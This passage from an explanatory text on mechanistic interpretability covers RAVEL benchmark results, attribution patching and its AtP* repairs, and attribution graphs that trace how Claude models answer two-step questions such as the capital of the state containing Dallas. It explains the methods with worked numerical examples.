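DAS scored highest in every column, although it led the neurons by only two points for Gemma's countries. The autoencoder features beat the neurons by one point in two columns and were behind in the other four. When scores were averaged over layers, the features were behind in all six. For countries, they were hardly better than copying the whole state, which does not separate the attributes at all.

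*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses MFA, a method that learns its features without labels. MFA divides a model's internal states into regions and describes each by its centre and by directions around it. With a trained mask to select among these parts, MFA beat sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL's validation data. It also beat the mask over neurons in five of six comparisons. Using only the centres of the regions, it scored 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. Much of what distinguishes one continent from another may therefore be the region that contains the model's internal state for a city, which a single feature direction might not capture well.

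### Removing country features one at a time

The benchmark swaps many features at once and checks a single answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examined how individual features affect the whole output. The study used Gemma-2-2B and three autoencoders for the model's state after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features.

They first trained masks on RAVEL's city and country prompts. The masks selected 12,900 features in one autoencoder, 2,828 in another and 3,654 in the third. Large numbers are unsurprising because the prompts covered cities in many countries, but these are still far more than one feature per country.

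The team then took each selected feature and up to 64 contexts in which it was active. For each context, they ran the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state, and again with the same reconstruction minus that feature:

effect = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

Using the reconstruction both times keeps the autoencoder's errors from counting as an effect of the feature.

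Removing a feature always changes the state along the same line, because each feature has a fixed writing direction. If later layers simply passed that change on, the logits would also change in the same pattern every time. To test this, the team scaled each effect to length 1 and compared the effects from different contexts:

consistency = average of (effect in context A · effect in context B) over all pairs of contexts

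The result is 1 if the pattern is always the same and close to 0 if the patterns have little in common. The team also looked for more complicated structure, such as effects that vary between contexts but stay within a few dimensions.

| Autoencoder | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Some low-dimensional structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
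| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features had a consistent effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely after one prompt and another language more likely after a different one. Amplifying a "France" feature therefore may not change the output in the same way in every context.

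Features involved in copying words or applying rules from the prompt were even less regular. Of the 80 that the team could classify, 74 had diffuse effects. This makes sense, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise a different logit in each.

Most of the country features didn't fit any clear pattern, and the results come from one layer of one model. They don't contradict the successful swaps in RAVEL. Removing one feature is a different intervention from replacing the values of a whole set of features with another city's, and features with irregular effects could still produce a reliable answer together.

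### Can the search create what it finds?

DAS does well in these comparisons, but it is trained to optimise the same result that the test measures. Mueller and colleagues find its lead unsurprising and treat DAS as a standard for methods that learn features without labels. A more serious worry is that a search with enough freedom might find a way to make the model answer "Japan" that is unrelated to how it normally recalls a country. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports such a case, in which DAS picked out a direction in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task.

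Testing on new cities answers part of this objection. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can easily memorise facts about the cities it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer-7 states. On the same cities in new prompts, the probes predicted every attribute almost perfectly, even latitude. On new cities, their accuracy fell to 78% for country and 18% for latitude. DAS changed the country in 83.8% of tests on new cities, so it can't simply have memorised each city's country.

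In the GPT-2 small study, Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs of cities at random, so the same 40 cities appeared in both training and testing. GPT-2 small's state has 768 dimensions, enough that DAS could find a subspace that works for those 40 cities and no others. The 94% DAS score in GPT-2 small is therefore weaker evidence than the lower scores on new cities in Llama 2.

Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, which RAVEL uses, is less prone to this problem than the inside of an MLP layer. They don't reject DAS as a whole, since they also used it to find a direction that they confirmed with separate experiments on the model's mechanism. But they require more evidence than a changed output, which is all that RAVEL's scores measure.

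DAS also fails on some tasks, so it can't create just any variable. Mueller and colleagues used it to look for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. In Gemma-2, its best score was 35%, which they describe as chance level, and in Llama-3.1 it was 65%. The models may not add numbers this way, or they may represent the carry in a form that a linear subspace can't capture.

More flexible searches could capture such forms, but they make the objection harder to answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Only one team entered the causal-variable track. It submitted two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. In Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the best score for country from 64% to 79%, for continent from 83% to 89% and for language from 70% to 79%.

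These gains are large, but Arad and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to locate almost any feature, even one the model doesn't have. The more flexible of the two versions did no better on RAVEL than the simpler one, so added flexibility alone didn't keep raising the score. But this doesn't show that either version found the variable the model uses, and Arad and colleagues call for more controls.

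Hoang and colleagues report that in one such control, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at their random starting values and found that they did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. If researchers can change a city's country almost as well with random features, a successful edit is poor evidence that training has found the model's own representation of countries.

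## Sacramento or Albany: scoring features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The experiments on Paris and Tokyo began with a known attribute, such as a city's country, and searched for the features that carry it. Researchers can also begin with a single answer and ask which features it depends on. Templeton and colleagues did this in Claude 3 Sonnet with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct completion is "Sacramento". The prompt doesn't name the team, the state or the capital, so the model has to connect Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, or at least with California, and California with Sacramento.

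The team had an autoencoder with about a million features and no second prompt to compare with. Removing the active features one by one would have required a separate run of the model for each. Gradients can be used to estimate the effect of each removal with far less computation.

### One run for every component

Patching a component and measuring the result takes one run of the model. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for every neuron of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On a 1,024-token prompt, it has 2.7 billion neuron values to patch, counting each neuron separately at each token. At a tenth of a second per run, patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take more than eight years.

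Attribution patching, which a member of the team had proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects at once. Write m for the logit difference in the original run and a for the value of one component. Patching replaces a with a′, the component's value in the counterfactual run. If the change is small, calculus gives

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The last factor, the gradient, is how fast m rises as a increases from its original value. The formula is called a first-order estimate because it treats m as a straight-line function of a with that slope. If the component is a vector, we multiply the difference in each of its numbers by that number's gradient and add the results.

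Researchers need two ordinary runs to obtain a and a′ for every component. They then make one backward pass, a calculation also used to train networks. It works back through the layers from the logit difference and produces the gradient for every internal value. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four.

Here is how the estimate works for four invented components, with Barcelona in the original prompt, Beijing in the counterfactual prompt, and m as the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China":

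| Component | Value for Barcelona | Value for Beijing | Gradient | Estimated change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Patching A should weaken the preference for "Spain" by about 1.6. Patching D should strengthen it, because D was lowering it. B has the same value in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The estimate of zero for C is less certain. A tiny change in C doesn't affect the logit difference, but patching changes C by 7, and the slope may differ over that range.

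The gradient accounts for effects that pass through later layers, so an early head that retrieves the country for a later MLP can get a high attribution score. Yu and colleagues' score for heads that favour Warsaw or London leaves out these effects.

### Barcelona and Beijing

Kramár and colleagues tested the estimate on several sizes of Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters. In one of their prompt pairs, the original prompt is "City: Barcelona" followed by "Country:" on the next line, and the model should continue with "Spain". The counterfactual prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing, so the answer becomes "China". The team chose places whose names are single tokens and checked that even a small Pythia model did well on both prompts.

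They copied values from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and measured the change in the log probability of "Spain". They then compared attribution patching's ranking of the components with the ranking from actual patching.

They propose ranking all components by the size of their estimated effect and then patching the top ones to find their true effects, so the estimate doesn't replace patching. If the estimate exaggerates a component's importance, patching that component reveals the mistake and takes one run. An important component with an estimate near zero is a bigger problem, because it ranks too low for researchers to patch it.

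Using the estimate, the team found the most important components in fewer runs than with any alternative they tried. The alternatives included patching random groups of components, and patching fixed blocks and then looking inside those with large effects. But the estimate also missed some important components, for two reasons.

### Saturated attention

Many of the missed components were the queries and keys of attention heads. Once a head puts almost all of its attention on one token, a small change in that token's score barely changes the attention weights that the softmax produces, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change in the score can still redirect the head completely.

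When only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is

weight = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s measures how far the token's score exceeds the others. Imagine a head with s = 6 on the city token when the city is Barcelona. Its attention weight there is 99.75%. Copying in the key from the Beijing run lowers s to 0 and the weight to 50%. If full attention from this head adds 4 to the logit difference, the patch lowers the difference by about 2.

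The slope of the curve at s = 6 is only 0.0025. The first-order estimate of the change in weight is therefore −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, and the estimated effect on the logit difference is 4 × −0.015 = −0.06. This is less than a thirtieth of the actual effect of the head's key, so the key could end up far down the ranking.

Starting from the middle of the curve produces the opposite error, an overestimate. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so a rise of 6 gives an estimated increase of 1.5 in a weight that can't exceed 1. The true increase is about 0.5. The overestimate does little harm because patching the component will reveal it.

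Kramár and colleagues repair the estimate by computing the first step exactly. For each query or key, they work out what the attention weights would be after the patch, and use the gradient only from there on:

estimated effect = (patched weight − original weight) × gradient of m with respect to the weight

In the example, this gives (0.50 − 0.9975) × 4 ≈ −2, which is right. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. For attention components on the Barcelona and Beijing pair, it accounted for most of the improvement over the basic method.

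### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the answer by several routes. It may raise the logit of "Spain" directly and also cause a later layer to lower it. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can be as large as the total effect.

If the direct effect is +2.0 and the effect through a later layer is −1.8, the true total is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

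The team's remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for every layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −1.98, the direct effect of 2.0 becomes visible. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the model has ten layers, with the component in layer 3 and the opposing effect in layer 7. Blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of 0 because it cuts off the component itself. Blocking layer 7 gives 2.0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.02. The score is (0 + 2.0 + 8 × 0.02) / 9 = 0.24. It is close to the true value of 0.2 only by luck, but it is large enough for researchers to notice the component and patch it.

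On the Barcelona and Beijing pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of the most important neurons that the basic method had missed. The team looked at three of these neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if other routes cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

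The method with both repairs is called AtP\*. It needs an extra backward pass for each layer, which is still far less computation than patching every neuron. Researchers who average over many prompt pairs may not need GradDrop, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. The average has to use absolute values here too, or a component that helps on one pair and hurts on the next would seem unimportant.

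### Estimating what was missed

Even with both repairs, a component with a large effect could have a low score, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random groups of the others, and compare the effects of groups with and without a given component. They use these differences to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large a missed effect could be.

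This check assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. That holds for the sum circuit described earlier, but not for AND and OR circuits.

Their results also come from only a few prompt pairs and one family of models. The team checked only whether the estimate ranks components correctly, so the results don't show that an estimated effect of 1.6 is close to the true effect. The team expects the estimate to work better for small components, such as neurons and heads, than for whole layers, because replacing a whole layer's state is a bigger change and a straight line is less likely to fit it.

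Autoencoder features are small components, and there are far more of them than neurons in a layer. Few are active at any one token, so it may be feasible to test the active ones without first estimating their effects. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token. For a 15-token prompt, that still means up to about 4,500 feature-token pairs, and removing each one takes a separate run.

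### Scoring features without a second prompt

Templeton and colleagues scored the features for the Kobe Bryant prompt with a variant of attribution patching. They used "Albany", the capital of New York, as the contrast answer. Claude 3 Sonnet gave it a higher probability than any other wrong capital that is a single token.

Recall that x is the model's state at one token, fᵢ(x) is the activity of feature i, and dᵢ is the direction in which that feature writes. The autoencoder reads the state halfway through the model. The backward pass gives the gradient of the logit difference at that point:

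g = gradient of [logit(Sacramento) − logit(Albany)] with respect to x

Setting feature i to zero removes fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the state. By the first-order estimate, this changes the logit difference by −fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · g). The attribution score is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so that a positive score means the feature supports "Sacramento":

attribution score of feature i = fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g)

If a feature has an activity of 4 and dᵢ · g is 0.5, its score is 2. Removing the feature should lower the logit difference by about 2.

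Ordinary attribution patching compares a component's value with its value on a second prompt. Here the comparison is with zero, so the only contrast is between the two answers. This choice affects which features can get a high score. Suppose the team had instead used a counterfactual prompt about a player for the New York Knicks, to which the right answer is "Albany". With invented values, the two versions would give these scores:

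| Feature | Activity, Bryant prompt | Activity, Knicks prompt | dᵢ · g | Score against zero | Score against the Knicks prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capitals | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| New York | 0 | 4 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Both versions detect the California feature. The capitals feature is equally active on both prompts, so only the comparison with zero detects it. The New York feature is inactive on the Bryant prompt, so comparing it with zero shows no difference. The comparison with the Knicks prompt does detect it, because switching it on would favour "Albany".

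Zero is a reasonable baseline for a single feature, since most features are inactive at most tokens. But setting one feature to zero may leave a combination that rarely occurs when the model reads ordinary text, such as one that represents Kobe Bryant, the Lakers and Los Angeles but not California.

To check the estimates, the team also ablated each active feature at each token. Ablation measures the full effect of removing a feature, including any nonlinear effects that the linear estimate leaves out.

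### Five features for Kobe Bryant

The five features with the largest ablation effects were, in order:

1. Kobe Bryant
2. California
3. Capitals
4. Los Angeles
5. The Los Angeles Lakers

The same five features had the highest attribution scores, in a slightly different order. The California feature is most active on text that follows a mention of California, rather than on the name itself. This fits the prompt, which refers to the state without naming it.

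The experiment shows that later layers use all five features, but the scores don't establish that the features form a chain from Bryant to the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and finally Sacramento. All five come from the same layer, so the experiment can't show whether the Lakers feature helped to produce the California feature or whether both came separately from Bryant's name.

The high score for the Kobe Bryant feature suggests that layers after the middle one still use information about Bryant. If they used only information about California, removing the Bryant feature would make no difference.

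Templeton and colleagues saw something similar with a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone right now and the model has to complete "John feels". They compared "sad" with "happy", and the top two features were one for the wish to be alone and one for sadness. The model had inferred a likely emotion but was still using what John said.

The capitals feature ranked third, which is a little surprising because a feature that favoured all capitals equally would cancel out of the logit difference. Perhaps later layers need both the California feature and the capitals feature to produce "Sacramento", much as Gemma needed both a country and a relation in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

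If features do work together like this, we can't treat their scores as shares of the answer. In a toy model, suppose the logit difference is the activity of the California feature (2) times the activity of the capitals feature (3), which is 6. Removing either feature reduces it to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 6, and the two effects add up to 12. The attribution scores are also 6 each, because the gradient for one feature is the activity of the other.

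### Activity, attribution and ablation

Picking out the most active features, a simpler way to find the important ones, would have worked badly on this prompt. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, the California feature was 97th and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd.

| How the top ten features were chosen | Number also in the top ten by ablation effect |
|---|---|
| Activity | 3 |
| Attribution score | 8 |

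The most active features often reflect the wording of a prompt. In the example about John, several were active mainly on the marker at the start of the text. Of the others, one responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be", and another to the word "alone". These features all describe the prompt accurately but explain little about why the model answers "sad".

Across the prompts about Bryant and John, attribution scores correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81, while activity correlated with them at only 0.12. Squaring these correlations shows that attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in ablation effects and activity for about 1%.

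This is good evidence that attribution is a better first filter than activity, but it comes from only two prompts. Most features probably have effects close to zero, in which case a few large effects could determine much of the correlation. An overlap of eight out of ten is high, but a researcher who ablated only the ten features with the highest attribution scores would still have missed two of the ten most important ones, so it is safer to ablate a longer list. Templeton and colleagues also suggest using AtP\* to get closer estimates.

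Agreement with ablation doesn't rule out an error that both methods share. If the Lakers and Los Angeles features formed an OR circuit, in which either one is enough to lead the model to California, ablating one alone would have little effect. The gradient might also be close to zero, in which case both methods would underrate both features.

### The team's biggest rival

Features for California and Los Angeles might matter for any question about Kobe Bryant, simply because the model associates him with those places. Templeton and colleagues tested this with the related prompt "The biggest rival of the team for which Kobe Bryant played basketball is the". The expected answer is the Boston Celtics, so they measured the features' effects on "Boston".

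The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had large effects and were now the top two. Features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors came next. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

We would expect this result if the model uses each feature where it is relevant. Both questions require the model to identify Bryant's team, but only the first depends on which state the team plays in. The result makes it unlikely that the California feature is just one of many associations with Bryant that influence every answer about him.

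The control changes the answer along with the question, so it can't show whether the model uses the California feature to look up a capital or the feature just raises the logits of all places in California, whatever the question. In either case, the feature would have a large effect on "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" and little effect on "Boston".

Using "Los Angeles" as the contrast answer could help separate these explanations, because a general preference for Californian places would then cancel out. A more demanding test is to replace California with another state inside the model.

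### Choosing a different contrast answer

Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant prompt a somewhat cherry-picked example. With some other contrast answers, attribution and ablation identified features less obviously related to Sacramento, such as features for trivia questions or for geographical locations in general.

They suspect that these features help the model continue with a city name at all. Something in the model has to steer it away from other grammatical continuations, such as saying that the capital of the state where Bryant played is the capital of the state where Bryant played, which is true but useless.

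The following invented example shows how such a feature can appear or disappear. The numbers are the amounts that each feature adds to the logits of four possible next words:

| Feature | Sacramento | Albany | Los Angeles | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Answer with a place name | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The California feature scores 3 and the place-name feature scores 0 when "Sacramento" is compared with "Albany". They score 3 and 2 when the comparison is with "the", and both score 0 when it is with "Los Angeles". In that last case, the features that matter would be those that distinguish a state's capital from its largest city. All of these scores are correct, but each comparison measures how much the features favor "Sacramento" over a different alternative.

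"Albany" therefore helps researchers find out how the model picks the right state, but is little help in finding out how it recognises that the sentence needs a city. A prompt pair usually supplies an obvious contrast answer, because the second prompt has its own correct completion. Without a pair, the researcher has to choose one. Kramár and colleagues avoided the choice by measuring only the log probability of the right answer. They note that the logit difference might suit a first-order estimate better, since it depends linearly on the final logits, but that it is sensitive to the contrast answer, which may not mean much when several completions are plausible.

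As a compromise, the formula used for Claude 3 Sonnet can also compare the logit of the right answer with the average logit of all tokens, which removes the need to pick one wrong answer. However, features that favour English words or place names can then score highly too, because they make "Sacramento" more likely than an average token.

The same method works for answers that aren't facts. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, Claude began its reply with "I", and the team looked for features that supported "cannot" as the next word. The feature with the highest attribution score responds to many kinds of harm, including drugs, credit-card theft and violence.

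### Missing features and one middle layer

Attribution can only score features that the autoencoder has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. They estimated that learning a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with around a billion working features.

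Kobe Bryant and California come up often enough to have their own features. For an obscure athlete from a small country, the model might take the same steps without any feature a researcher could label as the intermediate concept. The information could be spread over several broader features, or lie in the part of the model's state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The choice of layer is a further limitation. On some other prompts, the highest-scoring features mostly described the words of the prompt or the answer itself, and the team found no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that the model does most of the computation for those prompts before or after the middle layer, the only one they had studied in detail. At that layer, the intermediate concepts may no longer affect the answer because the model has already reached it, or they may not be there yet because the model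 hasn't combined the words of the prompt.

The team found some preliminary evidence of intermediate steps in other computations by using autoencoders for earlier and later layers. Researchers later traced features from layer to layer, and a later method, RelP, changes the backward pass to make the estimates more accurate.

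## Dallas and Austin: tracing a two-step answer

The five features for Kobe Bryant all came from one layer, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Lakers feature helped produce the California feature. To find out, researchers need features in every layer and a measure of how strongly each one activates the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used such a method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

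One of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues used was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised a similar sentence, or learned to associate Dallas with Austin because the two cities appear in the same texts. We can't tell which from the answer alone. The researchers found evidence of both the two-step route and a shortcut.

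### Features in place of the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder helps describe a model's state at one layer, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, again using few active features. Researchers can put the transcoder in the MLP's place and follow the computation through features rather than neurons.

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and a(ℓ) for the activities of that layer's features. Then

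a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E(ℓ) contains the reading directions of the features in layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves other values unchanged. D(k→ℓ) contains the directions in which features from layer k write at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output there. For example, the prediction for layer 3 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3.

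Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, summed over layers, plus a penalty for each active feature i:

λ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here dᵢ joins all the feature's writing directions into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh levels off at 1, so making a strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly discourages using many features at once.

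Letting features write to several layers makes the results easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1.

But the simpler version left out an interaction that appeared in the separate transcoders. There, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents how the model connects a capital with its country.

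### From a replacement model to a graph

Swapping every MLP for the transcoder's predictions produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

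Lindsey and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's real and predicted outputs as an "error node", and reuse the attention weights from the original run. These corrections guarantee exactly the same output as Claude, so the match isn't evidence that the two reach their answers in the same way.

The corrections also make the features' interactions simple to calculate. With the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps held fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

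contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a Texas feature has a threshold of 1. A Dallas feature with an activity of 6 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 3, a state feature contributes 0.8, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total is 3.5, so the Texas feature becomes active, mostly because of the Dallas feature. This sum is exact, but only for the replacement model, whereas attribution patching only approximates such effects.

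An attribution graph shows all these contributions as arrows between tokens, features, error nodes and possible answers. Researchers build the graph by working back from the answer and don't need a counterfactual prompt. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they prune those that matter least. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

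### Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin"

Even the pruned graphs are hard to read, so the team sorts features with similar roles into groups by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the groups included:

| Group | Features in it |
|---|---|
| Capital | Four respond most strongly to the exact word "capital"; others respond to the idea in several languages, including in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong |
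| Texas | Several respond to different Texan subjects, such as the state's law and government, but none is specific to Dallas or Austin |
| Say a capital | One promotes the names of US state capitals; another is often active just before a name like Paris, Warsaw or Canberra |
| Say Austin | One responds to landmarks in central Texas, but on this prompt its main effect is to promote "Austin" |

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, the capital features activate the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups raise the score of "Austin" both directly and by activating the "say Austin" group.

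The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" group, bypassing Texas. The model therefore seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated.

They also found a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" just when the model is about to give that answer, much like the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

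### Suppressing one group at a time

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested its predictions in Claude itself. They set all the features in one group to −2 times their normal activity, so that a feature with an activity of 3 went to −6, and recorded the answer. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which prevented them from adjusting a group until the experiment worked. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these results:

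| Group suppressed | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Texas | No clear answer; Austin falls to 6% |
| Capital | Texas (66%) |
| Say a capital | Texas (76%) |
| State | Austin (91%) |

Removing the Dallas features also made the Texas features inactive, but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. The model still produced a state capital, but lacked the information about which state. Without the "say a capital" features, it answered with the state itself. We would expect these errors if one set of features determines the state and another determines that the answer should be a capital.

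Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold other computations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer have to respond as the graph predicts. They also keep the attention weights from the original run, so suppressing the Dallas features can't change where the model attends. They therefore give most weight to the final answers, which the graph doesn't guarantee.

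Suppressing the Texas features shows that the model's answer depends on them, but not that they represent Texas. Many kinds of damage could lower the probability of "Austin" to 6%.

### California in place of Texas

If the Texas features represent the state, replacing them with California's should produce California's capital. The team tested this as follows:

1. They ran the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", built its graph, and identified a group of California features.
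2. They returned to the Dallas prompt and set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity.
3. They switched on the California features at twice their recorded strength.

Claude now answered "Sacramento". The team repeated the test with four other places, suppressing the Texas features by the same amount each time:

| Source of the inserted features | Place inserted | Strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
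| The state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

Deng and colleagues had already swapped countries inside Gemma, but their prompts named the country. The Dallas prompt never mentions Texas, so this experiment replaced an intermediate result that the model had computed.

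When the California features were inserted, "Sacramento" got 97% of the probability, presumably because the "say a capital" features were still active. This also helps answer a question left over from the Kobe Bryant prompt, whether a California feature just promotes everything Californian. If that were all it did, "Los Angeles" and "California" should have become strong candidates too. The inserted features seem to supply the state, and other parts of the model turn it into a capital.

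This depends on how the team grouped the features. They manually separated the features for California from those that promote "Sacramento", but a single feature can partly represent California and partly promote "Sacramento". If a few of the inserted features promote "Sacramento" directly, the swap would partly insert the answer.

The swap also can't show how much the model normally relies on the shortcut from Dallas. Suppose the Texas features add 3 to the logit of "Austin" relative to "Sacramento", and the shortcut adds 1. Removing the Texas features would leave a difference of +1, so "Austin" would still have the higher logit. Setting them to −2 times their normal activity would turn the +3 into −6, for a total of −5. The suppressed features would therefore outweigh the shortcut even before the California features are inserted, although the shortcut alone could have produced the right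 answer.

The three places that needed a strength of 8 aren't US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the mechanism that the Dallas prompt activates. The word "state", which was still in the prompt, may also have worked against an answer like "Beijing". Either way, eight times the recorded activity is far outside the normal range for those features, so the results for California and Georgia are better evidence of what the model does in ordinary use.

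### Prompts the graphs can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of those successes, so it shows that a model can take such an intermediate step but doesn't tell us how often it does.

Some failures come from the transcoder. If it has no features for an obscure place, error nodes dominate the graph, and researchers can't interpret them or trace what caused them. Error nodes contribute significantly even in the graphs the team chose to present. Each step loses some information, so long chains of reasoning are harder to trace than short ones.

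Other failures come from fixing the attention weights. The graph shows which information a head moved, but not why the head attended to it. On a multiple-choice question, for example, researchers can see that the model attended to option B, but not how it identified B as correct. When the answer copies an earlier word, the graph contains little more than an arrow from that word to the answer. For a prompt stating that London is the capital of Poland, the graph would explain very little about why the model repeated "London".

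The method also covers only one output token at a time, and the team hadn't applied it to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Interpreting a single graph can take a researcher over an hour.

A neat graph can also be wrong. Suppose two signals always occur together in the training text, and the MLP responds to the first. A transcoder that responds to the second will make the same predictions on that text, so the mistake shows up only when someone changes one signal without the other.

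Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by ablating features and measuring the effect on later ones. Influence strength in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good but leaves room for many individual errors. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The gap grew considerably over further layers, so an arrow between neighbouring steps is more reliable than a long path.

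### Ordinary neurons in Llama

Training a transcoder with millions of features takes a lot of computation, and its errors leave part of every graph unexplained. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried repeating the Dallas task without a transcoder, using the neurons inside the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. These neurons are already part of the model, so they need no further training and introduce no reconstruction error.

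Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that transcoders did better than neurons on every measure. But according to Arora and colleagues, the neurons in that comparison were selected by how active they were, not by how much they affected the answer. Activity is a poor guide to importance, as we saw for features with the Kobe Bryant prompt.

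Arora and colleagues also argue that some earlier studies measured the wrong numbers by using the MLP's output, where each number mixes contributions from many neurons. In tests on grammar, sets chosen from the neurons' own values could be about 100 times smaller than sets chosen from the output.

### RelP

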